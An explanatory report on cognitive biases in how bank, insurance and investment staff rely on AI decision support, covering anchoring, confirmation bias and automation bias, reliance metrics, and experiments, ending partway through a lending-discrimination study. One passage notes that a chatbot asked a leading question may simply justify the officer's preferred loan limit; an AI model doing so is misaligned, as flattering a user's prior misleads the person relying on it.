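# Cognitive biases in staff reliance on AI decision support, and how regulated financial firms control them

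## How staff use AI outputs, and how reliance on them is measured

AI decision support is an AI system that gives a score, recommendation, draft or summary to a person who makes the final decision. Banks, insurers and investment firms use it to help staff decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent and what a claim is worth. The reviewer is the staff member who sees the output and may accept, change or reject it. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation.

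Firms keep a reviewer partly to catch the AI's mistakes, but reviewers also make mistakes, some of which follow regular patterns that psychologists call cognitive biases. Reviewers over-rely on the AI when they follow it though it is wrong and they would otherwise have been right, and under-rely on it when they reject it though it is right and their own answer is wrong. A firm that trains its staff only to distrust the tool may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so it has to measure both.

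### Where staff meet AI recommendations

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 fintechs and established financial institutions for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 81% were adopting AI at some level. AI had reached at least the pilot stage in fraud detection at 57% of firms, in credit risk and underwriting at 54%, and in money-laundering and customer-identity checks at 52%, though many of these systems were still pilots.

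The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 86% of 196 responding firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two rounds, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so the two figures are roughly comparable at best. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of the reported systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Among the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which carry out a series of steps toward a goal. Most of those agents supported decisions that people still made and executed, and only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy.

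What that person sees varies a good deal. In credit approval it may be a score or a proposed limit, and increasingly a written case as well. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a regional bank whose "AI Approver Assistant" extracts figures from small firms' documents and drafts the credit narrative. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of its content as valuable reference material. Accuracy a little above 80% still leaves many wrong figures to find, and the case study does not report how many the approvers found.

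In fraud and anti-money-laundering teams, a system scans transactions and flags some of them, and an investigator closes or escalates each alert. Some tools now also write the investigator's narrative. In insurance, a language model may give a claims adjuster a first reading of a claim or an underwriter a draft assessment. One insurer in the Financial Stability Board's report receives about 4,000 requests a month for quick quotes, and its system drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, which used to take staff one to three days. Investment advisers and relationship managers get suggested trades, client briefings and proposals.

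Measuring reliance on drafts and summaries differs from measuring reliance on scores. Staff accept or reject a score as a whole, but a two-page summary contains dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong, and its worst fault may be an omission.

### One loan file

A small furniture maker applies for a credit line. An AI tool pulls figures from its accounts and bank statements, estimates what the business can repay, and recommends a limit of £60,000 with a paragraph of reasons. Before opening the recommendation, the loan officer reads the accounts and notes a limit of £40,000. She then reads the AI's figure and reasons, goes back to the cash-flow page, and approves £52,000.

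That makes three numbers: a first judgement, a piece of advice and a final decision. If the bank's system stores only the advice and the decision, an auditor can't tell how much the officer relied on the AI. Cutting the AI's figure by £8,000, from £60,000 to £52,000, looks like healthy scepticism, but the record would be the same whether she first thought of £52,000 and ignored the tool or first thought of £40,000 and moved most of the way toward the AI's figure.

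### Four biases, and one name for the result

Four biases could have shaped what the officer did.

Anchoring occurs when a value seen earlier pulls a judgement toward it more than the information it provides justifies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, showing that even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates. If the officer had known that the £60,000 came from another customer's file and still approved more than she otherwise would have, the whole difference would be due to anchoring.

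Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept or give weight to evidence more readily when it agrees with what one already believes. An officer who likes an applicant may welcome the AI's favourable paragraph and skim the caveats.

Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If one furniture maker defaulted last month, another looks riskier than its accounts suggest.

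Loss aversion means weighing a loss from a reference point more heavily than an equal gain. With the AI's £60,000 as the reference point, the officer may fear a loss from overruling the tool more than she values an equal gain.

A fifth term, algorithm aversion, means discounting an algorithm's advice more than its record warrants, for example by ignoring a generally accurate tool after one embarrassing error.

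Regulators mostly use a different term, automation bias. The Financial Stability Board treats it as a synonym for over-reliance and defines it as trusting automated output too much, without critical thought. That definition includes a cause, trust. A firm can observe the error itself, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong AI output but would have been right without it. It is clearer to use "automation bias" for that error, whatever its cause, because several causes produce it.

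Suppose the tool had counted a one-off insurance payout as ordinary sales, making its £60,000 limit far too high, and four officers each approved close to that amount. The first saw the figure before opening the accounts and stayed close to it. The second already thought the business was sound, so she welcomed the high figure and did not check the sales line. The third noticed the payout and doubted the limit. She signed anyway because she would have to explain herself if she cut the limit and lost the customer, but not if she followed the tool. The fourth had eleven more files to clear before five o'clock. The bank's records would show the same error in all four cases. Hiding the tool's figure until officers have written down their own would help against anchoring, but it would not help the third officer, who spotted the problem and feared being blamed.

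Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely too much on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it did make the resulting errors larger. In some earlier experiments people relied on automation more under time pressure, and in others they relied on it less. The pathology study is small and its task is very different from lending, but it is reason enough to check whether time pressure is the cause before assuming that it is.

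Psychologists also distinguish errors of commission, where a person accepts wrong output, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Teams that review alerts are especially exposed to errors of omission. If the system doesn't flag a suspicious payment, the investigator has no alert to override, and the missed payment won't appear in statistics on how alerts are handled.

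### Weight on advice

For decisions that end in a number, such as a credit limit, a claim reserve or a price, the standard measure is weight on advice. It is the share of the distance from the reviewer's first estimate to the AI's figure that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For the furniture maker, the weight is (52,000 − 40,000) / (60,000 − 40,000), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the officer kept her original estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's figure. A negative weight means she changed her estimate in the direction away from the AI's figure.

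Is 0.6 too much? The number alone cannot settle that, because the right weight depends on how accurate the officer and the AI are. Suppose both make errors that average out to zero, and that the officer's errors have nothing to do with the AI's. Blending the two figures then lets some of the errors cancel. The weight that makes the blend most accurate, measured by average squared error, is

best weight on the AI = (officer's error)² / [(officer's error)² + (AI's error)²]

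where "error" stands for the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely errors spread. If the officer's is £10,000 and the AI's is £5,000, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8, and she moved too little. If the AI's is £20,000, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2, and she moved much too far. The cost of a poor weight is easy to work out:

| Weight on the AI | Spread of final errors, accurate AI (£5,000) | Spread of final errors, inaccurate AI (£20,000) |
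|---|---|---|
| 0 (officer alone) | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 0.2 | £8,060 | **£8,940** |
| 0.6 | £5,000 | £12,650 |
| 0.8 | **£4,470** | £16,120 |
| 1 (AI alone) | £5,000 | £20,000 |

An officer who always gives the accurate AI a weight of 0.6 does exactly as well as that AI alone, so her reading of the accounts adds no accuracy. If she always gives the inaccurate AI the same weight, she does worse than if she had never seen its figure.

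When the two are equally accurate, the formula gives 0.5, which is the source of a common rule of thumb. Rosbach and colleagues report that taking on half of well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, but that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards it. They also cite a study in which general practitioners assessed cancer risk with an AI's help and gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54. Neither average shows a bias, because 0.3 may be too much weight for a poor tool and 0.54 is too little for an excellent one.

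The assumption of unrelated errors is doubtful in a bank, because the officer and the tool use the same accounts. If the accounts flatter the business, both estimates will be too high, and combining them will not cancel the shared error. If the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.5, the best weight on the accurate AI rises from 0.8 to 1, and the best weight on the inaccurate one falls from 0.2 to 0. Blending then no longer helps, and the bank should use the better of the two estimates. A reviewer can improve on the tool's estimate by drawing on information the tool lacks, such as what the owner said on the phone about a lost contract.

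The formula divides by zero if the officer's first figure equals the AI's. If the figures nearly match, it gives misleading scores. For example, an officer who starts at £40,000, sees £41,000 and rounds up to £42,000 scores 2. Researchers often clip values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can pull the average toward the middle and hide how strong the effect is.

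An alternative measure divides the size of the officer's move by that move plus the remaining distance to the AI's figure. It always falls between 0 and 1, and for the furniture maker it also gives 0.6. But it ignores direction, so an officer who drops from £40,000 to £30,000 on seeing the AI's £60,000 scores 0.25, the same as one who rises to £45,000. The pathology study used a third approach, fitting a statistical model that predicts the final figure from both the first estimate and the AI's. No single file can then ruin the result. In that study, the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

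Whichever version a firm chooses, it should average over many files, because an officer who scores 0.6 on one afternoon may have had a good reason.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

Many decisions are between two options, such as approving or declining a loan, or closing or escalating an alert. For these, the useful measures are how often a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one and how often she fails to change a wrong answer to a right one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by whether the person's first decision was right, whether the AI was right, and what the person did next. It counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, because a reviewer who already agreed with the AI shows no sign of having relied on it.

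Take 100 approve-or-decline decisions in which the AI was wrong 30 times. On those 30 files the reviewers' own first answers were right in 24, and in 9 of the 24 they gave way to the AI. The other 70 files, on which the AI was right, complete the picture:

| First answer | AI | Cases | Ended with the AI's answer | Kept own answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 9 | 15 | Over-reliance: 9/24 = 37.5% |
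| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 | Under-reliance: 8/20 = 40% |
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | n/a | No disagreement |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | n/a | No disagreement |

von Felten and colleagues report the mirror images of these rates: how often people stick with a correct answer against wrong advice (here 62.5%) and how often they switch from a wrong answer to correct advice (here 60%). Ideally both would be 100%.

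The choice of denominator changes how serious the problem looks. Nine surrenders are 37.5% of the 24 opportunities but only 9% of all 100 files. Comparing a firm's figure with a published one, such as the 7% in the pathology study, therefore requires first checking what each was divided by. With only 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% also runs from roughly 21% to 57%, which is too wide for a bank to rank one branch against another.

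These measures require the firm to know when the AI was wrong, which is difficult in lending. A default may take a year or more to appear, a sound borrower can default through bad luck, and an applicant who was turned down never gets the chance to repay. A firm can instead have experienced staff decide a sample of files again without seeing the AI's output, or run a seeded-error test, which places known wrong outputs among ordinary cases. If the output is a credit limit, the firm also has to decide in advance how close it must be to count as correct. For a language-model summary, the natural approach is to assess each checkable statement separately.

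### Why the override rate is not enough

Override rates are easy to calculate because most systems that record both a recommendation and a decision can produce one. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms track overrides and, with AI agents, look into cases where people approve everything without changes. This is a reasonable way to decide where to investigate, but it cannot establish whether anything is wrong or what the problem is.

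In the example, reviewers settled on the AI's answer in 77 cases and overrode it in 23. They were also right in 77 cases, but the matching totals are a coincidence. In a second branch with the same files and the same first answers, reviewers gave way to wrong advice in only 3 of 24 cases and accepted good advice in 18 of the 20 cases where they needed it.

| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
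| Override rate | 23% | 23% |
| Over-reliance | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Under-reliance | 40% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 77 | 89 |

A manager watching the override rate would see no difference between the two branches. Staff at the first branch accept some AI outputs they should override and override others they should accept, and these errors offset each other in the total.

Agreement can also be high when the AI has no influence on reviewers. In this example, reviewers who never opened the AI's recommendation would still match it in 56 of 100 cases, because both would often reach the same answer. Chance agreement is much higher when one answer dominates. If an AI tool and an investigator each close 95% of money-laundering alerts, and each chooses which ones at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. A 90% agreement rate might therefore come from careful, independent work, from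 reviewers approving the AI's output without checking it, or from the AI and the reviewer both guessing.

What the override rate lacks is the answer the reviewer would have given without the AI. There are two ways to get it.

The direct way to measure reliance is to record a first judgement before the AI's output appears, as the loan officer did. Each file then gives its own weight on advice, or its own cell in the table. But this takes time, and it changes the task, because a reviewer who has committed herself to £40,000 may defend it more stubbornly than one who never wrote a number down. It also suits some work badly. To form a first view of a 60-page file before seeing the AI's summary, staff would have to read all 60 pages, which the summary was meant to spare them.

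The other way is to show reviewers the AI's output on a random selection of files, withhold it on the rest, and compare the results. The firm can use closed files so that no customer's application depends on the selection. On files where the AI was wrong, the reviewers in the example would be right 80% of the time without its output (24 of 30) and 50% of the time with it (15 of 30). Wrong advice therefore lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points. Dividing that drop by 80% gives 37.5% again, provided wrong advice never leads a mistaken reviewer to the right answer. Randomising cannot identify which individual decisions the AI influenced, but it lets reviewers work as they normally do, and it works for summaries and drafts.

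A first judgement may also lose its independence over time. von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay people diagnose fictitious patients before and after seeing an AI's advice, and noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence the answers people gave before they saw its advice on the next case. A loan officer who has read a thousand recommendations may have learned to judge cases as the tool does, including its mistakes. Her first figure will then be close to the AI's, and the over-reliance rate will look low because few disagreements are left to count. Comparing her with colleagues who have not used the tool, or with her own decisions from before she used it, would help to show how much her judgement has changed.

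## Anchoring on the AI's first number or verdict

When a loan officer moves from £40,000 toward an AI's £60,000, anchoring is only the part of the move that the information in the AI's figure does not justify. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration used a number that held no information. They spun a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%, as Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*. The anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so people gave the wheel's number a weight of about 0.36 when the right weight was zero.

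An AI's recommendation usually deserves some weight, so it is harder to prove that a reviewer has anchored on it. Reviewers can also anchor on how a tool's first few outputs turned out, and trust or distrust later ones as a result.

### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop at the first value that seems plausible, because going further takes effort. Suppose an officer would accept any limit between £38,000 and £50,000 for the furniture maker. If the AI proposes £60,000, she works down and stops at £50,000. If it proposes £30,000, she works up and stops at £38,000. The customer's limit differs by £12,000 even though the accounts are the same. If this explanation is right, anchoring should weaken when people have more time and strengthen when they are rushed or distracted.

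A rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that the anchor affects which facts come to mind. An officer who sees £60,000 wonders whether the business could support that much, so she thinks of the new contract and the strong summer before the unpaid invoices. Extra time would then help little if she spent it finding more favourable facts. Asking her why the figure might be too high should help more. A list of reasons supporting the AI's figure should strengthen the anchor's effect. Both mechanisms may operate at once.

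### When moving toward the AI is learning

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, wrote down a formula for yes-or-no decisions that separates bias from learning. If both answers were equally likely at the start, it reduces to

odds that the AI is right = (odds from the AI's verdict)^β × (odds from the reviewer's own reading)^α

When α and β are both 1, each piece of evidence gets its proper weight. Anchoring means β is above 1, and selective accessibility distorts α.

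If an AI that is right 70% of the time recommends approving a loan, the odds that it is right are 7 to 3, or 2.33. The loan officer's own reading of the accounts favours declining by 3 to 1. Multiplying 2.33 by 1/3 gives combined odds of 0.78, or a 44% chance that the AI is right, so she should decline. If she anchors on the AI's verdict with a β of 2, which squares the AI's odds, the combined odds rise to 1.81, or 64%, and she approves.

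Suppose instead that she weighs the evidence properly, but her manager has told her that the tool is right 85% of the time. The odds become 5.67 × 1/3, or 1.89, and she approves with 65% confidence. Her decision and confidence are almost the same as in the anchored case, but the error comes from what her manager told her. The remedy is to give her the correct accuracy figure, since training her to resist anchoring would not fix this error.

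*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) is an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations. It also allows that a person who appears to give a recommendation the wrong weight may be combining the evidence correctly, but with only a rough idea of how informative the AI is. The paper notes that the usual benchmark treats the recommendation as independent of what the person has seen, given the true answer. That assumption is doubtful when the officer and the tool read the same accounts, an overlap that also affects the best weight to put on an AI's figure.

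### More time with a wrong verdict

Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested whether more time weakens anchoring. They paid 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a course. After 15 practice cases, participants made 36 predictions with an AI's verdict on the screen and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct verdict. Participants rejected the reversed verdicts 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

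This is only loosely consistent with insufficient adjustment. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second, so the true effect could be very small. Participants may also have needed the time just to read ten facts about a student and find a reason to disagree. Collins similarly objects that disagreement rates cannot show whether people are adjusting from an anchor or deferring to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to.

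His more basic complaint is that the researchers told participants the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, but in the test it was right only 58.3% of the time. Participants who believed the 85% figure had good reason to follow the AI.

The second experiment had 479 participants, some of whom worked without the AI. The others saw its verdicts and three facts about each student that the AI lacked. Some of them had extra time on cases where the AI's confidence was low, and some of those also saw a label showing that confidence.

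| Group | Seconds per case when AI confidence was low | Correct when the AI was wrong and its confidence low | Correct on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, extra time when confidence was low | 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| AI, extra time and a confidence label | 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

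Seeing a wrong verdict made people's decisions much worse, and extra time alone barely improved them. This is evidence that insufficient adjustment is not the whole explanation, and that extra time is not an effective remedy. The label seems to have helped, perhaps because people could see when to doubt the AI. But everyone who saw the label also had extra time, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

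Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because the AI helped people on the cases it got right. Collins notes that whatever made participants follow fewer wrong verdicts also made them follow fewer right ones. He thinks people more often give a good model too little weight. Using data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, he found that people who could change ten of a model's forecasts had larger errors than the model alone.

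### Pathologists and the AI's percentage

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far pathology experts shifted toward the AI's figure by dividing the size of the move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the figure. The average shift was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 under a 10-second countdown. In a statistical model, the weight on the AI's figure also rose under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

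Insufficient adjustment predicts more anchoring under time pressure, but a sensible expert would also rely more on the AI in that situation, because outside advice deserves more weight when one's own reading becomes less accurate. Without the AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 with one. The AI's help lowered these errors to 11.7 and 12.2 points, so the extra reliance may have been worthwhile. Zong and Guo's 2022 experiment on consumers' price judgements, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of time pressure on anchoring.

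More experienced participants shifted less. The study sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and the shift was about 0.06 smaller with each step up. The difference between the lowest and highest bands would be 0.18, though only two participants were in the lowest. Experts who were more confident in their first estimates also shifted slightly less. Neither result shows better judgement, because shifting less can also mean ignoring good advice.

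The study's main weakness is that nobody read the images a second time without the AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and the measure counts any change as a shift. Some of the weight measured by the statistical model may also have nothing to do with anchoring, because an expert who looks again may get closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI's figure, even while ignoring the AI.

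The same problem affects a useful comparison in the study's appendix. When the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, its figure had a weight of 0.74. When it was further away, the weight was 0.30. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as a sign that anchoring persists even when advice is poor. But the experts could not know for certain which figures were poor, and it is reasonable to give some weight in most cases to a tool that is useful on average. The drop from 0.74 to 0.30 is more encouraging, since it suggests that the experts could partly tell good figures from bad ones. However, they would tend to correct a bad first estimate on a second look even without the AI, which inflates the 0.74.

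### House prices and explanations

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, using six facts about each house. The participants revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw a SHAP explanation, a common format that shows how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. For example, one screen showed a prediction of $134,900, including a $13,300 reduction because the house had no fireplace.

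The researchers used two AIs of similar accuracy. Adding the SHAP explanation moved people's final estimates closer to the AI's prediction. The average distance fell from 22.6% of the sale price to 21.1% with the first AI, and from 25.9% to 20.3% with the second. The explanation did not make people's estimates more accurate. Seeing the first AI's advice cut their average error by 6.0 percentage points without the explanation and 5.9 with it, and seeing the second AI's advice cut it by 6.3 and 6.2.

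Selective accessibility would predict this, since the explanation lists reasons for the AI's price. The evidence is weak, however, because the paper gives no significance test for the distances, and a minority of estimates very far from the AI's price pulled the averages up. The reason to suspect anchoring in Guo and colleagues' experiment is that the explanation brought people closer to the AI's price without making them more accurate. Closeness alone would not show bias, since people in the experiment did better with the AI's help. In another house-price study, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants also tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI.

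A different explanation did better with one of the AIs. It highlighted features in the SHAP list where the AI had useful information that people's own estimates tended to miss. With the first AI, which used all six facts, this cut the average error by 6.9 points, and the final estimates were further from the AI's figure on average than with SHAP alone. With the second AI, which used only four of the facts, it cut the error by 5.3 points, a smaller reduction than with no explanation. A bank therefore cannot assume that an explanation will make reviewers more or less independent.

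### First impressions of the whole system

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, studied how users respond when a tool starts well or badly. They gave students a system that searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients, and asked them to check whether kitchen staff were following nine rules. Four rules involved things the system recognised well, four involved things it often got wrong, and the ninth was an attention check. Half of the participants saw the system's strengths first, and the other half saw its weaknesses first. Some in each half also saw explanations of the system's answers. The analysis covered 110 students.

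People who saw the system's strengths first made more errors in judging the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group later underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. These effects were modest, with the order accounting for about 6% of the variation in each measure, and explanations did not remove them. Explanations made people more confident in predicting what the system would do, but their predictions were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations.

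The extra errors alone do not prove bias, because someone who has seen a tool succeed four times has some reason to trust it the fifth time. The later underestimates are better evidence, because by then everyone had worked through the same nine rules and the order should no longer have mattered. But participants chose their own searches, so they had not all seen exactly the same results.

A much larger experiment found no such effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that they were told an AI had taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves. The first three were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and everyone then checked the same seven answers, four of them wrong. Whether the first three were correct made no meaningful difference to how many later errors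 people caught or how many correct answers they changed.

Differences between the tasks could explain this. In the cooking study, people could learn which things the system was bad at, and they had to rely on it to search 30 videos. In the emissions study, they could check each answer against the table in front of them. Some may also have missed the early errors and so not formed a bad impression. The emissions task is closer to what a credit analyst does with an AI's extract from company accounts, and that study's sample was about 25 times larger. For that kind of work, the better evidence suggests that first impressions don't last. The question is still open for tools whose output is hard to check.

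### Loan amounts, collateral values and risk grades

None of these experiments used bank staff or real credit files, so applying them to lending is a matter of inference.

Loan amounts probably leave more room for anchoring than the experimental tasks did. A tumour percentage has a correct value, but several loan limits may be defensible for the same business, and an officer who adjusts the AI's figure only until it seems reasonable can stop at the nearest defensible limit. These studies did not test this, or whether an extra half-hour on a file would help. Rastogi and colleagues compared 10 seconds with 25, which is weak evidence about work that takes an afternoon.

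The house-price experiments resemble collateral valuation, but their participants were members of the public working from a short list of facts. A professional valuer may have visited the property and know what sold on the same street. The pathology results suggest that experience might reduce the influence of an AI valuation, but applying that to valuers is a guess. In interviews for *Comparables XAI* (2026), property professionals said they were willing to try AI tools but wanted explanations. One preferred explanations based on comparable sales because they matched existing practice and were quick to verify. However, if the tool chooses the sales, a valuer could confirm that all of them are accurate and still overlook a cheaper sale next door that the tool left out. The interviews did not examine whether that happens.

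A bank that counts only changed risk grades will miss some of the AI's influence on its officers. If the bank grades borrowers from 1 to 10, a shift of half a grade in an officer's judgment will leave many grades unchanged and move others by a full grade, depending on how close the borrower was to a boundary. The pathology study's 7% rate of overturned correct answers has the same limitation, because the study counted an estimate as wrong only if it fell on the wrong side of a 25% threshold. A bank could ask officers for a probability of default as well as a grade, and measure the shift in that probability.

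Staff also form first impressions when a firm launches a new tool. A bank might reasonably begin with simple files, where the tool does well, and add complicated ones later. Nourani and colleagues' results suggest that staff could then trust the tool too much on the complicated files, while Beck and colleagues' results suggest that they would judge each file afresh. Both experiments used short tasks, so neither shows what happens after months of daily use.

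### Signs in a firm's records

The clearest warning is that final values stay close to the AI's figure however accurate that figure turns out to be. Suppose a bank looks back at properties that have since sold, and compares two teams of valuers:

| Average distance between the final valuation and the AI's figure | AI within 5% of the sale price | AI at least 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3% | 4% |
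| Team B | 3% | 13% |

Team B moved away from the AI's figure when it was badly wrong, while Team A hardly moved. Before blaming anchoring, the bank should check whether the files contained any sign of the error. Prices may have fallen after the valuation, which no valuer could have corrected for. The bank should also check that the teams handled similar properties. If Team A missed signs that were in the files, anchoring is one possible cause, along with heavy workloads and fear of overruling the tool.

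Staff's written reasons can help distinguish these causes. If they mention only facts from the AI's explanation, even though the file contains important facts against it, selective accessibility becomes a more likely cause. Time records are harder to interpret. Quick reviews may end closer to the AI's figure because the reviewer rushed, or because the file was easy and the AI was right.

A bank can check whether first impressions of the tool last by comparing staff who started using it when it was performing well with staff who started when it was performing badly. If the two groups had similar training and prior experience but still treat similar files differently a year later, their first impressions may be the reason.

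A bank can also check how much the AI's figure influences officers when the model changes. Suppose a new version raises its recommended limits for small manufacturers by £10,000, although the applicants are no different, and the limits that officers approve rise by £6,000. The AI's figure then has a weight of about 0.6 in their decisions. If the new version is more accurate, some or all of that rise is justified. If a data fault caused the increase, the £6,000 is the resulting error in approved limits, but it is not necessarily evidence of bias, because the officers had no reason to distrust the figure.

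Officers' behaviour after they hear about the fault is more revealing. Suppose the bank withdraws the faulty figures and asks officers to reassess the open files. If their new limits remain higher than those for similar businesses whose files never showed a faulty figure, the officers are still giving weight to a number they know is wrong.

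## Confirmation bias in accepting and rejecting AI advice

Unlike anchoring, confirmation bias requires an officer to already have an opinion about the file. The loan officer who put the furniture maker at £40,000 has one before she opens the AI's recommendation, and a colleague who has known the owner for ten years may have one before he opens the accounts.

If the AI also proposes £40,000, the officer may accept the figure because it matches hers, even if she and the tool have misread the same invoice. She may also check the AI's work only when its figure differs from hers. For example, she might go back to the cash-flow page to look for a mistake if the tool proposes £60,000, but accept a £40,000 proposal that contains an equally serious one. If the AI is a chatbot, she can ask it why £40,000 is a sensible limit, a leading question that may lead it to justify that figure.

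Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, which gives guidance for clinicians, uses "confirmation bias" only for uncritically accepting AI output that fits one's intuition. It calls dismissing output that contradicts one's intuition "rejection bias". The distinction is useful to a bank because the two habits cause different errors. Reviewers who accept output because it fits their intuition miss mistakes they share with the AI, while those who dismiss output that contradicts it rely on the AI too little.

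### When agreement is evidence

It is often correct for staff to trust AI advice more when it agrees with their own judgment. Suppose an officer working alone makes the right approve-or-decline decision on 70 files out of 100, the AI is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 56 files and both wrong on 6. When they agree, the answer is right 56 times out of 62, or 90% of the time, which is more often than either is right alone.

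The calculation changes if they tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when both work from the same flattering accounts. Suppose both are wrong on 15 files instead of 6:

| Per 100 files | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI agree | 62 | 80 |
| They agree and both are wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 90% | 81% |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 63% | 75% |

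When the officer and the AI make the same mistakes, an answer they agree on is hardly more reliable than the AI's answer alone. The officer sees more agreement than before, but each agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

Officers also have good reason to spend more time on disagreements, because either they or the AI must be wrong on those files. But if they check only those files, 6 decisions per 100 will still be wrong in one case and 15 in the other, even if their checking is perfect.

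### What an experiment must hold fixed

Several studies report that people accept AI advice more often when it matches their first answer. That alone is not evidence of bias, because people who ignore the AI would show the same pattern.

To test for confirmation bias, an experimenter has to vary whether the advice agrees with the reviewer while keeping the case and the quality of the advice the same. This is difficult when there are only two possible answers, because advice that contradicts a reviewer's correct answer must be wrong. The experimenter also has to measure something that agreement can change, such as the reviewer's confidence or the number of documents she opens.

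Rastogi and colleagues' formula for combining an AI's verdict with a person's own reading gives a correct benchmark for that person's confidence. If the officer is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, agreement should raise her confidence in her answer from 70% to 90%. Disagreement should lower it to 37%, so she should switch. If she reports 90% after agreement but 54% after disagreement, she has given the AI's verdict full weight when it agreed with her (β = 1) and half weight when it didn't (β = 0.5), and she keeps an answer she should have changed.

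The experimenter also needs to know how confident the staff member was before she saw the advice. If she was already 85% sure of her answer, weighing the AI's verdict properly would still leave her 59% sure of it after a disagreement. She would keep her answer because she overrates her own judgment, without any confirmation bias. Feedback on her past decisions would correct this better than training about bias.

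### The Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment with banking and human-resources professionals, run by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. The experiment examined whether human reviewers prevent a discriminatory AI from producing discriminatory decisions, and whether they spoil the advice of a fair one.

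The researchers first created applicants whose later behaviour they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and also played a lending game. Each player received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and then chose how much to return. On average, they completed 61 sums and returned 108 units.

The researchers used these results to train four models, two for lending and two for hiring. One model in each pair, the discriminatory AI, used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The other, the fair AI, left out gender and nationality. Both discriminatory models strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. Leaving out the two characteristics reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too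 high because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the models on.

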